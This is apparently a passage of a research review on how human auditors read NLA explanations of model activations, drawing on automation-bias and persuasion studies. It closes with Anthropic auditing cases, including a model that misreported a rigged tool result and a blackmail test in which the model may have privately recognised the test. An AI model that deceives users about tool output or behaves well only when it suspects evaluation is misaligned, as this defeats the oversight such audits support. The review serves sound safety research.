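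The intensive-care display is a poor match for an NLA on its own. The physicians saw a recommendation with explanations attached, whereas an NLA gives only an explanation, and the auditor has to draw a conclusion from it. The display is more like an auditing agent's report that a model has a hidden motive, with NLA explanations quoted in support. An auditor reading such a report might study the agent's conclusion and skim the quotations, much as the physicians seem to have concentrated on the recommended dose.

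Position effects probably carry over to NLA explanations, since they appear in both search pages and chatbot answers. They may be weak for a single explanation, because people tend to finish short texts and reread them. They should matter more when an auditor scrolls through explanations for dozens of tokens. An auditor who favours the opening paragraphs would then be most familiar with the text that mattered least to the reconstruction score in the Gemma deletion experiment.

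The figures on skipped explanations apply least well to auditors, who are looking for problems and have professional reasons to read closely. In many studies, online participants earn the same for a quick answer. But the effect of agreement could still hold for auditors. An auditor who already suspects that a model has detected it is being tested may spend less time on an explanation that supports this suspicion, and such explanations are the most likely to end up in a report.

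The effect of feedback is harder to assess. Spillner and colleagues never told participants whether a choice was right, and the physicians learned only at the end that the advice was artificial, so the experiments resemble an audit in this respect. But they lasted about an hour at most, and the physicians had years of experience seeing how patients respond to treatment. Auditors may read NLA explanations for months without finding out which claims about a model's thinking were true. Over that time they could become more careful or more careless readers, and a single laboratory session would not show which.

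## Experiments on automation bias and failure to check

Professionals often follow wrong advice from an automated aid, even when they have the information to catch the error. Researchers can't reliably detect this from gaze data, so they plant errors in the advice and measure how people's decisions change. Experience often reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The experiments concern flight instruments, diagnoses and drug doses, not explanations of model internals.

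### Two kinds of error

People make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from an automated aid, either without checking it against other available information or despite that information. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid didn't report it. Skitka measured both kinds of error in *Automation*, a NASA report on 80 undergraduates who performed a simulated flight task.

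The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges for events that required a button press. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

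Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the gauges or map contradicted every one, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The aid still improved performance, from 83.7 correct responses to 88.7. An aid can therefore help people on average while causing errors that they would rarely make without it.

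These errors were related to a belief that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments. The belief had a correlation of 0.44 with omission errors and 0.66 with commission errors. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, but this relationship was weaker. Overrating the aid doesn't explain the errors, because on average the students thought it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent.

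*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on two errors, overlooking events that an automated aid misses and following its wrong instructions, and proposes that both result from how people allocate attention. Complacency, or failing to monitor an automated system closely enough, occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. For example, a student working a joystick has to neglect it for a moment to read a gauge that an automated aid also monitors. If the aid is usually right, reading the gauge usually changes nothing, so the student stops doing it. After that, nothing prompts the student to check the gauge when the aid misses an event, and the student follows a wrong instruction without looking.

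Skitka also considers the possibility that people who make commission errors see the contradicting information but give it less weight than the aid's instruction. Putting the evidence closer to the explanation would help an auditor who hasn't looked at the evidence, but not one who has looked and discounted it.

In a second experiment, Skitka warned some students about both errors and told them to verify every instruction. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they missed unannounced events about as often as everyone else. Knowing about the problem seems to help people question an aid's instructions, but not notice events the aid misses.

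### Physicians with wrong advice from a chatbot

Unlike the students, who were novices responding to simple prompts, auditors are trained and read prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 that is closer to an auditor's situation. Its 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

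| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of the errors in the three altered ones. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, and all six were about equally hard, the physicians offered bad advice made the right first choice in only about 62 per cent of the altered cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

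The trial doesn't show how many physicians believed the errors, because it had no group without AI advice. Some of the difference may come from losing good advice, since a physician who ignored a wrong recommendation and then missed the diagnosis unaided would also have scored lower than one who received the right answer. All the participants had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it wasn't enough.

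A registry entry for the trial, Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists fatigue, a preference for efficiency over thoroughness and diffusion of responsibility among the possible causes of automation bias. But the two groups differed only in the advice they received, so the results can't separate these causes.

### How much experience helps

Radiology provides a clearer comparison between levels of experience. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, although the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's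 effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so their results on those mammograms didn't show how differently they would respond to wrong suggestions. Even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The experiment doesn't compare performance with and without suggestions, and nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, so the figures don't predict how often radiologists make such errors at work.

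Professionals also make omission errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which an AI system sometimes failed to flag a cancer. When this happened, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71 to 39 per cent, and readers looked less at those images.

Experience may help people judge advice better, rather than make them more suspicious of all advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested physicians and medical students on middle-ear infections. One index measured how much wrong advice misled them, and another measured how much they held on to their own wrong diagnoses despite good advice. On both, a value above 1 indicates a problem. Medical students did worse on both, scoring 1.4 and 1.1, while physicians with at least eleven years of experience scored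 0.9 and 0.68.

Results from other studies are less consistent. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found nine studies in which AI assistance helped experts and non-experts about equally, six in which it helped non-experts more, and two in which it helped experts more. Experts tended to trust AI less, but the ten studies of how they acted on its advice gave mixed results.

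It's also unclear how much experience helps an auditor. Auditors rarely find out which claims about a model's motives were true, so an experienced auditor could resemble an experienced radiologist when checking a quotation but still judge motives like a beginner.

Enjoying careful thought may not protect people either. In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalysed two online experiments on loan and job applications, looking at 133 decisions in which the AI prediction was wrong and had low confidence. People who enjoyed effortful thought less copied the wrong answer about 28 per cent of the time when given a general rule or summary of the model's behaviour, and about 11 per cent of the time when told which details had influenced the prediction. Among people who enjoyed it more, copying was higher with the second kind of explanation, at about 24 per cent compared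 with 17 per cent.

This evidence is weak because the interaction was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041) and the published regression coefficients imply much higher rates of copying for the hiring task. Still, it does not support the assumption that analytical readers will not be misled by a detailed explanation.

### Feedback after every case

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether professionals stop trusting a bad aid once they see its results. They recruited 105 physicians online, who decided whether to treat each of 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated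 ones recovered in both groups.

They gave the drug to 89 per cent of the patients with the "high" label and 56 per cent of those with the "low" label. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The right answer for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. The average rating was 51 for the low-sensitivity group but 69.5 for the high-sensitivity group.

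The physicians' own choices may have made the labels look correct. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients in the high-sensitivity group would recover, compared with about 14 of 30 in the other group, entirely because physicians treated the first group more often. They also left only about three patients in the high-sensitivity group untreated, so they could hardly tell how many would have recovered without the drug.

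In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians didn't realize it. Trusting the labels at first was reasonable in both experiments, because the physicians had no other information about the patients. But they didn't learn enough from the outcomes to correct their trust. Physicians who rated the AI system as more reliable were not significantly more likely to follow its labels, so asking auditors how much they trust a tool might not reveal how much they rely on it.

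### Physicians who rejected bad advice

Other experiments are more encouraging. In the intensive-care simulation, Festor and colleagues asked the physicians whether they would stop the AI system's recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The physicians said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe doses. The figure rises to 92 per cent if we include cases in which they asked for a senior or second opinion, which would probably also have led to the dose being stopped. Junior physicians stopped slightly fewer than senior ones, though the difference wasn't significant, and asked for a second opinion much more often (70 per cent of the time, compared with 28).

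Conditions in the simulation favoured good judgement. The physicians had their own doses to compare with the extreme ones, were under no time pressure, and knew from the researchers that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients in practice. But a physician who rejected a recommendation could still be influenced by it. The researchers measured what fraction of the distance from the initial dose to the recommended one each physician moved, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. Similarly, an auditor could dismiss a claim that a model is scheming and still read the rest of the transcript with more suspicion.

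The physicians would also have stopped 29 per cent of the safe recommendations. Some of these refusals may be reasonable, since there is no agreed best dose for such patients, but people sometimes underuse good advice. Cau and Spano found that participants were less likely to follow correct predictions when the stated confidence was low.

Experts can improve on poor advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians six difficult cases of the kind on which the researchers' AI system performed badly. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent if they had always followed the recommendations. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice did so 42.9 per cent of the time. The researchers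 suggest that a definite recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. The 31.8 per cent figure does not show how well physicians would have done without any advice.

### Which conditions an audit shares

Physicians rejected bad advice most reliably when they had time and an opinion of their own to compare it with. Auditors with thousands of explanations to read often have neither. However, unlike the students in the flight task, auditors can stop and think, so workload may affect them less than it affected the students. None of the trials with physicians compared heavy and light workloads.

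Automation bias also depends on how often the aid is right. The flight aid was right about 88 of the 100 events, whereas most of the specific claims in NLA explanations are false. An auditor who looks up names and quotations will soon notice this and may become more careful, just as students who expected more wrong instructions seem to have been more careful. But the Opus 4.6 NLA was right about most themes. An auditor who only checks whether an explanation fits the subject of the transcript will find that it usually does, and may then trust its claims about motives too.

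Checking those claims is also much harder. The students only had to glance at a gauge, and many still didn't. An auditor can search a transcript for a quotation almost as easily, but testing a claim about a motive requires an experiment, such as steering the model, and the result may still be ambiguous. If people skip checks because they take effort, they will skip these most often. Even regular feedback might not correct the habit, since it wasn't enough for the physicians Vinas and colleagues tested.

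### False motives and misleading silence

No experiment with physicians or students involved statements about an AI model's motives, so what follows is inference.

An auditor could make a commission error by accepting a false statement of motive. For example, an NLA explanation might state that a model suspects a test when the activation only reflects that the prompt is formatted like a benchmark. The auditor might then report that the model behaved well because it knew it was being tested, even if the transcript contains signs that it took the situation to be real. Conversely, an auditor might stop investigating a harmful action because an explanation falsely states that the model is trying to help the user.

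Strictly, a commission error requires other information that the person could have checked. For many claims about motives, an auditor has no such information. The mistake in those cases is failing to notice that there is no evidence to check.

An auditor would make an omission error by treating a model as innocent because its explanations don't mention deception. NLAs do leave out relevant information, as they did with the hint in Denamganaï's test and, at later layers, with the test model's hidden motive.

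An explanation that doesn't mention deception may be only weak evidence of honesty. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 per cent of transcripts involve deception, and that the explanations mention it in 40 per cent of those transcripts and 1 per cent of the honest ones. A mention raises the probability of deception from 10 to about 82 per cent, but the absence of a mention lowers it only to about 6 per cent. An auditor who found the mentions reliable might easily assume that their absence was equally informative.

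Selective follow-up could strengthen this impression. If auditors mainly investigate transcripts whose explanations mention deception, they will find most problems there, much as the physicians saw more recoveries in the group they treated more often. They would need to examine some of the unflagged transcripts just as closely to find out how much the tool misses.

A second auditor may not help. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in which both members had to watch the instruments, and the pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. The second student also had arithmetic problems to solve, so a colleague with nothing else to do might be more useful. But if two auditors read the same explanation and neither opens the transcript, they will miss the same things.

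## Experiments on what makes an explanation persuasive

People are more confident in an AI system's answer when it comes with a longer explanation, and they accept wrong answers more often when the system gives reasons for them. In most experiments, the explanations did little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People also do barely better than chance at identifying which sentences in a model's written reasoning influenced later ones. None of these experiments used explanations of activations, so applying their results to auditors is an inference.

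### Which steps of the reasoning mattered?

Many models write reasoning text before they answer. In the experiment closest to an auditor's task, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, 2025) tested whether readers could identify which sentences of that text a model was relying on.

They had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 school maths problems each and split the resulting 30 texts into sentences, which they call steps. To find out what a later step (the target) depended on, they deleted one earlier step, left everything else in place, and had the model write the target again. The target depends on the deleted step if its meaning changes:

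next sentence (problem, all earlier steps) ≉ next sentence (problem, all earlier steps except one)

Here ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The researchers never deleted the step just before the target, because the model would have written that step again. They also removed the randomness from the models' writing, so only the deletion could cause a change. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10, and the researchers kept only the clear cases, rated at most 2 or at least 8.

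Eighty native English speakers with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed a maths problem and the model's reasoning up to a target step, with four earlier steps marked. Only one of the four changed the target when deleted, and participants had to pick it. As a hint, they saw how the target would begin without that earlier step.

Participants averaged 29 per cent correct answers, with individual scores from 12 to 48. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the average is what we would expect if they had known about 5 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because they spent 52 seconds on a typical question and could earn a bonus for a high score. People who took longer did no better, and neither did those with a scientific background or those who already knew about reasoning texts.

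Agreement between readers was a poor guide too. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same step, but the most popular choice was right on only ten of them (40 per cent). Random choices would get at least ten right about 7 per cent of the time. Two auditors may agree about how a model reached its answer just because they read the text in the same natural way.

Participants got 37.8 per cent right on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9 per cent on Qwen3's, which is below chance. There were only about 25 questions per model, so the gap could come from the particular questions used. But the below-chance score on Qwen3's texts suggests that plausible explanations led readers to choose the wrong step.

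In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out the weekly total. The target step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though the earlier step that mentions the 60 metres is an obvious choice. Without the "Hmm" remark, the model's next sentence begins "So first, maybe I should find".

The same example shows a weakness of the test. The problem gives the length of a sprint, so the model can still find the number after losing the step that repeats it. Deleting a repeated fact can therefore fail to reveal that the model depends on it, as also happens when two claims in an NLA explanation carry the same fact. Deleting the remark may also have changed only the order in which the model wrote things down. Participants could therefore have had a fair idea of where the information came from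 and still answered incorrectly. Levy and colleagues treat success on this test as a necessary condition for understanding a model's process from its text, which seems a little strong, since they measured whether people can predict the effect of one deletion on one sentence.

But an auditor would need this skill to judge by eye which parts of an NLA explanation the fidelity score depends on. In Dingeto's story about Mia, the reconstructor relied most on the false word "paint" and hardly at all on the only true word. It's hard to see how a reader could have guessed that, so running the deletion is safer than trusting an impression.

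Reasoning text is part of the process that leads to a model's answer, because the model reads its earlier sentences as it writes later ones. But the model under audit never reads the NLA's explanation. If the explanation presents one thought as leading to another, that order comes from the verbalizer, and the auditor has even less reason to take it as the order of events inside the model.

### Confidence without accuracy

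Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested the effect of length directly. In one experiment, 179 people estimated how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Some answers came only with a statement of certainty of about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Others had a short explanation of roughly 24 to 34 words or a long one of 64 to 115.

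People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in answers with long ones, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is chance. This difference is small enough to count as moderate evidence of no effect. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, so they contained useful information about which answers were right, and the explanations mostly failed to convey it.

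People were much less confident in an answer after "I am not sure" than after "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people were better at judging the answers. NLA explanations seldom include such hedges, and it isn't obvious what the hedges could be based on, because FVE isn't an estimate of whether an explanation is right in the way that a model's probability for an answer is an estimate of whether that answer is right.

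Most participants knew too little about the subjects to judge the answers, and on the multiple-choice questions they agreed with the model 82 per cent of the time. Auditors are similarly limited in judging claims about activations.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) comes closer to testing whether explanations help auditors know what a model will do next. In its user study, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without the model's explanations. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. They seem to have made the predictions without explanations first, so practice may account for part of the extra confidence.

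### Reasons for wrong answers

Wrong answers are where persuasive explanations do the most damage. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from an invented model called Theta. Theta was wrong half the time, though participants didn't know this. Some of its answers had an explanation, some had links to sources, and some had both. The table gives the share of participants whose final answer matched Theta's:

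| What participants saw | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high from the start because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a useful aid should.

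When Theta gave no sources, participants rated its explanations for right and wrong answers almost identically as justifications, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was right and gave no sources, 71 per cent wanted to ask one after an answer alone, compared with 28 per cent after an answer with an explanation. This would be bad in an audit, where the explanation is supposed to start an investigation.

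Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who had clicked on one answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who hadn't. This suggests the sources helped, although people who click may be more careful anyway.

People are also more wary of explanations that contradict themselves. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 per cent when it was consistent. Only three explanations had contradictions, so the particular questions may explain some of the gap. NLA explanations contradict themselves fairly often. For example, one gave three different real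 names for Jonn Hart. Editing these explanations to read more smoothly could remove a useful warning without making the remaining claims more accurate.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) measured how much explanations change beliefs. Their 1,192 participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw a verdict from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. Labelling a false news headline as true raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. Labelling a true headline as false lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

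The researchers used GPT-3, an early language model, to write several explanations per headline and selected from them, so these are the effects of fairly good deceptive explanations. The trivia half of the experiment looks less reliable. In one of its published examples, the claim that an aeroplane's black box is black is labelled true, but flight recorders are orange.

Reflective people were not clearly better protected against deceptive explanations. Participants who did well on a test of resisting their first intuition were moved about as much as the others. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more when it came with a deceptive explanation. However, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation's logic was bad, meaning that the reason given would not have established the verdict even if true.

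Readers thus seem better at noticing faulty arguments than made-up facts. This is a problem for readers of NLA explanations, which mostly describe and rarely argue. The sentence about the white jacket, for example, contains no faulty inference that might alert a reader.

The format of an explanation can also persuade. In the experiment on student dropouts by Spillner and colleagues, every format gave the same information. Among participants without AI experience, written text multiplied the odds of switching to the AI system's suggestion by about 6.5 compared with no explanation (plausible range 2 to 22), while highlighting had no clear effect. These participants switched 77 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 73 per cent when it was wrong, so the text persuaded them without helping them tell good suggestions from bad ones. Participants with AI experience, who are more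 like auditors, switched 51 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 37 per cent when it was wrong, so they were harder to mislead but also rejected about half of the good suggestions.

### Specific detail and displayed numbers

There is less evidence on whether detail makes an explanation persuasive. One deceptive explanation in the headline experiment supported an invented event called "Abort-a-Palooza" with a named campaign, a bus tour and a stop in Raleigh. Such details look researched, but Danry and colleagues did not compare detailed explanations with vague ones.

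Cau and Spano compared explanations of a single application with more general ones. When the AI prediction was right, the explanation of the individual case raised the odds of a correct decision by a factor of about 1.5. When the prediction was wrong and had low confidence, the effect went in opposite directions for more and less analytical people. Detail therefore sometimes makes people more willing to follow advice, but its effect when the advice is wrong is unsettled. The details in this study also came from the application in front of the reader, unlike the names an NLA invents.

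The AI system's displayed confidence mattered more than the type of explanation. When the prediction was right, people's odds of deciding correctly were nearly three times as high if the displayed confidence was high. The display probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because high-confidence cases may also have been easier. A fidelity score such as FVE also appears beside an explanation, and an auditor could easily misread an FVE of 0.8 as 80 per cent confidence in every sentence. None of these experiments tested how people read such a score.

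### Technical wording that explains nothing

Psychologists have studied a similar problem. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant statements about the brain to good and bad explanations of psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. The irrelevant sentence added to both attributed the effect to frontal lobe circuitry "known to be involved in self-knowledge".

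In the original experiment, novices and neuroscience students rated bad explanations higher when they included an irrelevant sentence about the brain, but neuroscience experts did not. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, repeated the test online with 430 people. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. Unlike in the original experiment, they found no evidence that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. In their classroom version, which had 887 students and only one finding to explain, students rated good explanations highest without the brain sentence.

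Väth and colleagues cite an analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild effect in laypeople. They also cite several studies that ruled out explanation length as the cause, so the effect seems to be separate from the effect of longer explanations on confidence.

The bad explanations in their experiment only repeated the result, so it also tested explanations that carry no information. On a scale from −3 to 3, these averaged 0.20, compared with 0.89 for the good ones. People noticed the difference, but on average they were mildly satisfied with a restatement, and even some experienced neuroscientists rated these explanations highly. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* mentions earlier evidence that people prefer explanations that add an empty label for the thing being explained. These experiments measured how satisfying people found an explanation, not whether they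 would act on it.

An NLA explanation could have the same fault, as in this invented example: "The model declined because its refusal representation was active." This sounds like a mechanism, but unless someone has tested what that representation does, the auditor may learn only that the model declined. A neuroscientist can use general knowledge of the brain to dismiss the frontal lobe remark, but auditors usually have no comparable knowledge of a particular activation.

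The bigger gap is that none of these experiments varied statements about the model's motives. The nearest evidence comes from interviews with 16 ChatGPT users in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Nine thought its answers included a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached them, some because of the step-by-step format. Three others, who all knew language models well, firmly rejected the idea. Readers have more reason to take an NLA explanation this way, because the tool is meant to describe internal states. A direct test would give auditors the same transcript and explanation, with and without a sentence about the model's motive, and compare their conclusions.

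### When explanations make checking cheap

Explanations don't always make people more gullible. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, they may as well accept the answer. In their example, a user estimates the calories in a photo of a meal, and an explanation that lists calories for each ingredient leaves about as much work as before.

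In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. For easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance, meaning how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. Much earlier research had found the same. For harder mazes, people who received explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggested exit. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance more, and higher pay for correct answers also reduced it.

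These results fit the experiment with Theta, where people found little they could check in the explanations themselves but could use the sources to check them. They also suggest that auditors will make more effort than people solving mazes online, because auditors have more at stake. But motivation only helps if auditors have a way to check an explanation with reasonable effort.

A rough calculation shows why it often isn't. A check is worth making if

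p × q × L > c

where p is the probability that the claim is false, q is the probability that the check would reveal this, L is the cost of believing a false claim, and c is the cost of checking. The following numbers are invented. Suppose half of all claims are false and each one that an auditor believes wastes 20 hours. Searching a transcript for a quotation takes a minute and always settles the matter, so it saves ten hours on average. Testing a claim about a motive by steering the model takes eight hours and exposes a false claim 60 per cent of the time, which saves only six. An auditor counting hours would skip the second check, even knowing that half of such claims are false. If missing a dangerous model costs far more than 20 hours, the check becomes worthwhile, but hardly for every explanation in a long transcript.

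NLA explanations also do little to make claims easier to check. A good explanation of a maze lets someone confirm the exit with less work than solving the maze alone. An NLA explanation describes what an activation represents but doesn't show how the numbers lead to that conclusion. Auditors can't do the task alone either, because they can't read the activation unaided. They can easily check only the claims about the input, which are the ones they need least.

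### Persuasive features, fidelity scores and truth

Some features that might make an explanation convincing also affect its fidelity score, and at least one is a sign that a claim is false. The last two columns of the table cover NLAs and use results from the deletion, rewriting and truth-rate experiments. A blank cell means none of the studies described so far measured this, though others may have.

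| Feature | Does it persuade readers? | Does the fidelity score reward it? | Does it predict truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Yes, it raises confidence (Steyvers and colleagues) | Probably, since cutting explanations to two or three sentences lowered FVE | |
| Specific detail | Sometimes, depending on the reader (Cau and Spano) | Rarely for one detail, more for many changed together | No, it predicts falsehood: about 24% of the most specific claims were true, against 64% of themes |
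| Mechanism talk | It satisfies less expert readers (Väth and colleagues) | | |
| Motive talk | | | |
| Fluency | | Apparently not, since making explanations more coherent lowered FVE | |

The entry for length needs care because shortening an explanation removes information as well as words. Padding might persuade a reader without helping the reconstructor. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* cites earlier research that people without time or expertise use fluency as a sign of quality, but its own experiment didn't vary fluency.

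## How auditors read these explanations in practice

Anthropic's auditors use NLA explanations mainly to get ideas about why a model behaved oddly, which they then test by other means. In two of their best-documented cases, they found good independent evidence for their idea, once in the training data and once by tracing the model's computation. In a third, about a model's hidden belief that it was being tested, the evidence is only indirect. These accounts come mostly from Anthropic, and they describe what the researchers found striking rather than where they looked.

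### A reply in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary from outside Anthropic, describes the published example. The model replied in Russian to someone in distress who wrote in English at three in the morning, with their mother asleep in the next room and a glass of vodka nearby.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were struck that the explanations mentioned Russian at tokens before the word "vodka", the apparent cause of the model's Russian reply. When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They then took five transcripts with replies in five different languages and used software to count mentions of each language in the explanations. The explanations named the language of the eventual reply well before it began, while mentions of other foreign languages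 stayed near zero, so the NLA wasn't just naming foreign languages at random.

The model settled on a language before the prompt gave any plausible reason to, so the researchers suspected faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. They looked for such data and found it. They can hardly imagine what question to an activation oracle would have led them to the same observation.

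This check supports the diagnosis better than it supports the wording of the explanations, which described a model fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. A model trained on such data might instead represent that the text reads like a translation from Russian, or only that the reply should be in Russian. Any of these would have led the researchers to the same data. They could repair the data without knowing which was right, but someone citing the case as evidence of what Claude believes about its users would need to know. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would be stronger evidence of the cause than finding them.

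In a related case, Opus 4.6 kept writing a wrong answer, such as 48, although its own calculations gave 24. The researchers suspected that the model had memorized maths problems with wrong answers before they used the NLA. They report that the explanations helped them trace the behaviour to its source. But an auditor with a theory in mind may notice the phrases that fit it and overlook the rest.

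### A misreported tool result

Automated tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output when it was surprising, so in this case the auditors knew what behavior they wanted to understand before they read any explanations. In one transcript, a user told the model to work out a simple sum by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. According to the system prompt, the user couldn't see tool outputs and the model should report results accurately. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

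According to the explanations, the model had worked out 491 in advance and was relying on that answer. At the token where it answered, the explanations also mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect. Many auditors would stop at the word "deception", but the researchers checked the preceding tokens and found no such references there. They concluded that the model registered the discrepancy as it answered and hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

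As an independent check, they used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was reading the problem. These features contributed more to the model's answer than a feature for numbers ending in 92 that was active on the tool's output.

The graph confirms that the model had its own answer and gave it more weight. It doesn't show whether the model was deceptive, because the graph could look the same whether the model innocently trusted its own arithmetic or knowingly hid the tool's result. The reassuring interpretation depends on deception not being mentioned earlier, but NLAs often leave out relevant things. The outside commentary favors the researchers' interpretation but calls it uncertain, which seems fair.

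### Anthropic's reading rules

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for their themes and giving little weight to individual claims. A claim deserves more weight if it recurs in the explanations of several tokens. Auditors should compare claims about the input with the transcript and treat other claims as hypotheses until another method confirms them.

The truth rates for different kinds of claims support the first two rules, but only for claims about the input. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a stronger version of the rule about repetition, describing consistent mentions of a concept across positions as "solid evidence". That goes too far, because explanations of neighbouring tokens aren't independent.

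### Hidden awareness of being tested

In one safety test, Anthropic checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after it learns that he is going to replace it and is having an affair. In the published transcript, Opus 4.6 decides against blackmail, and its written reasoning never mentions a test. But an NLA explanation contained the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the model believed this, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would act in a real situation.

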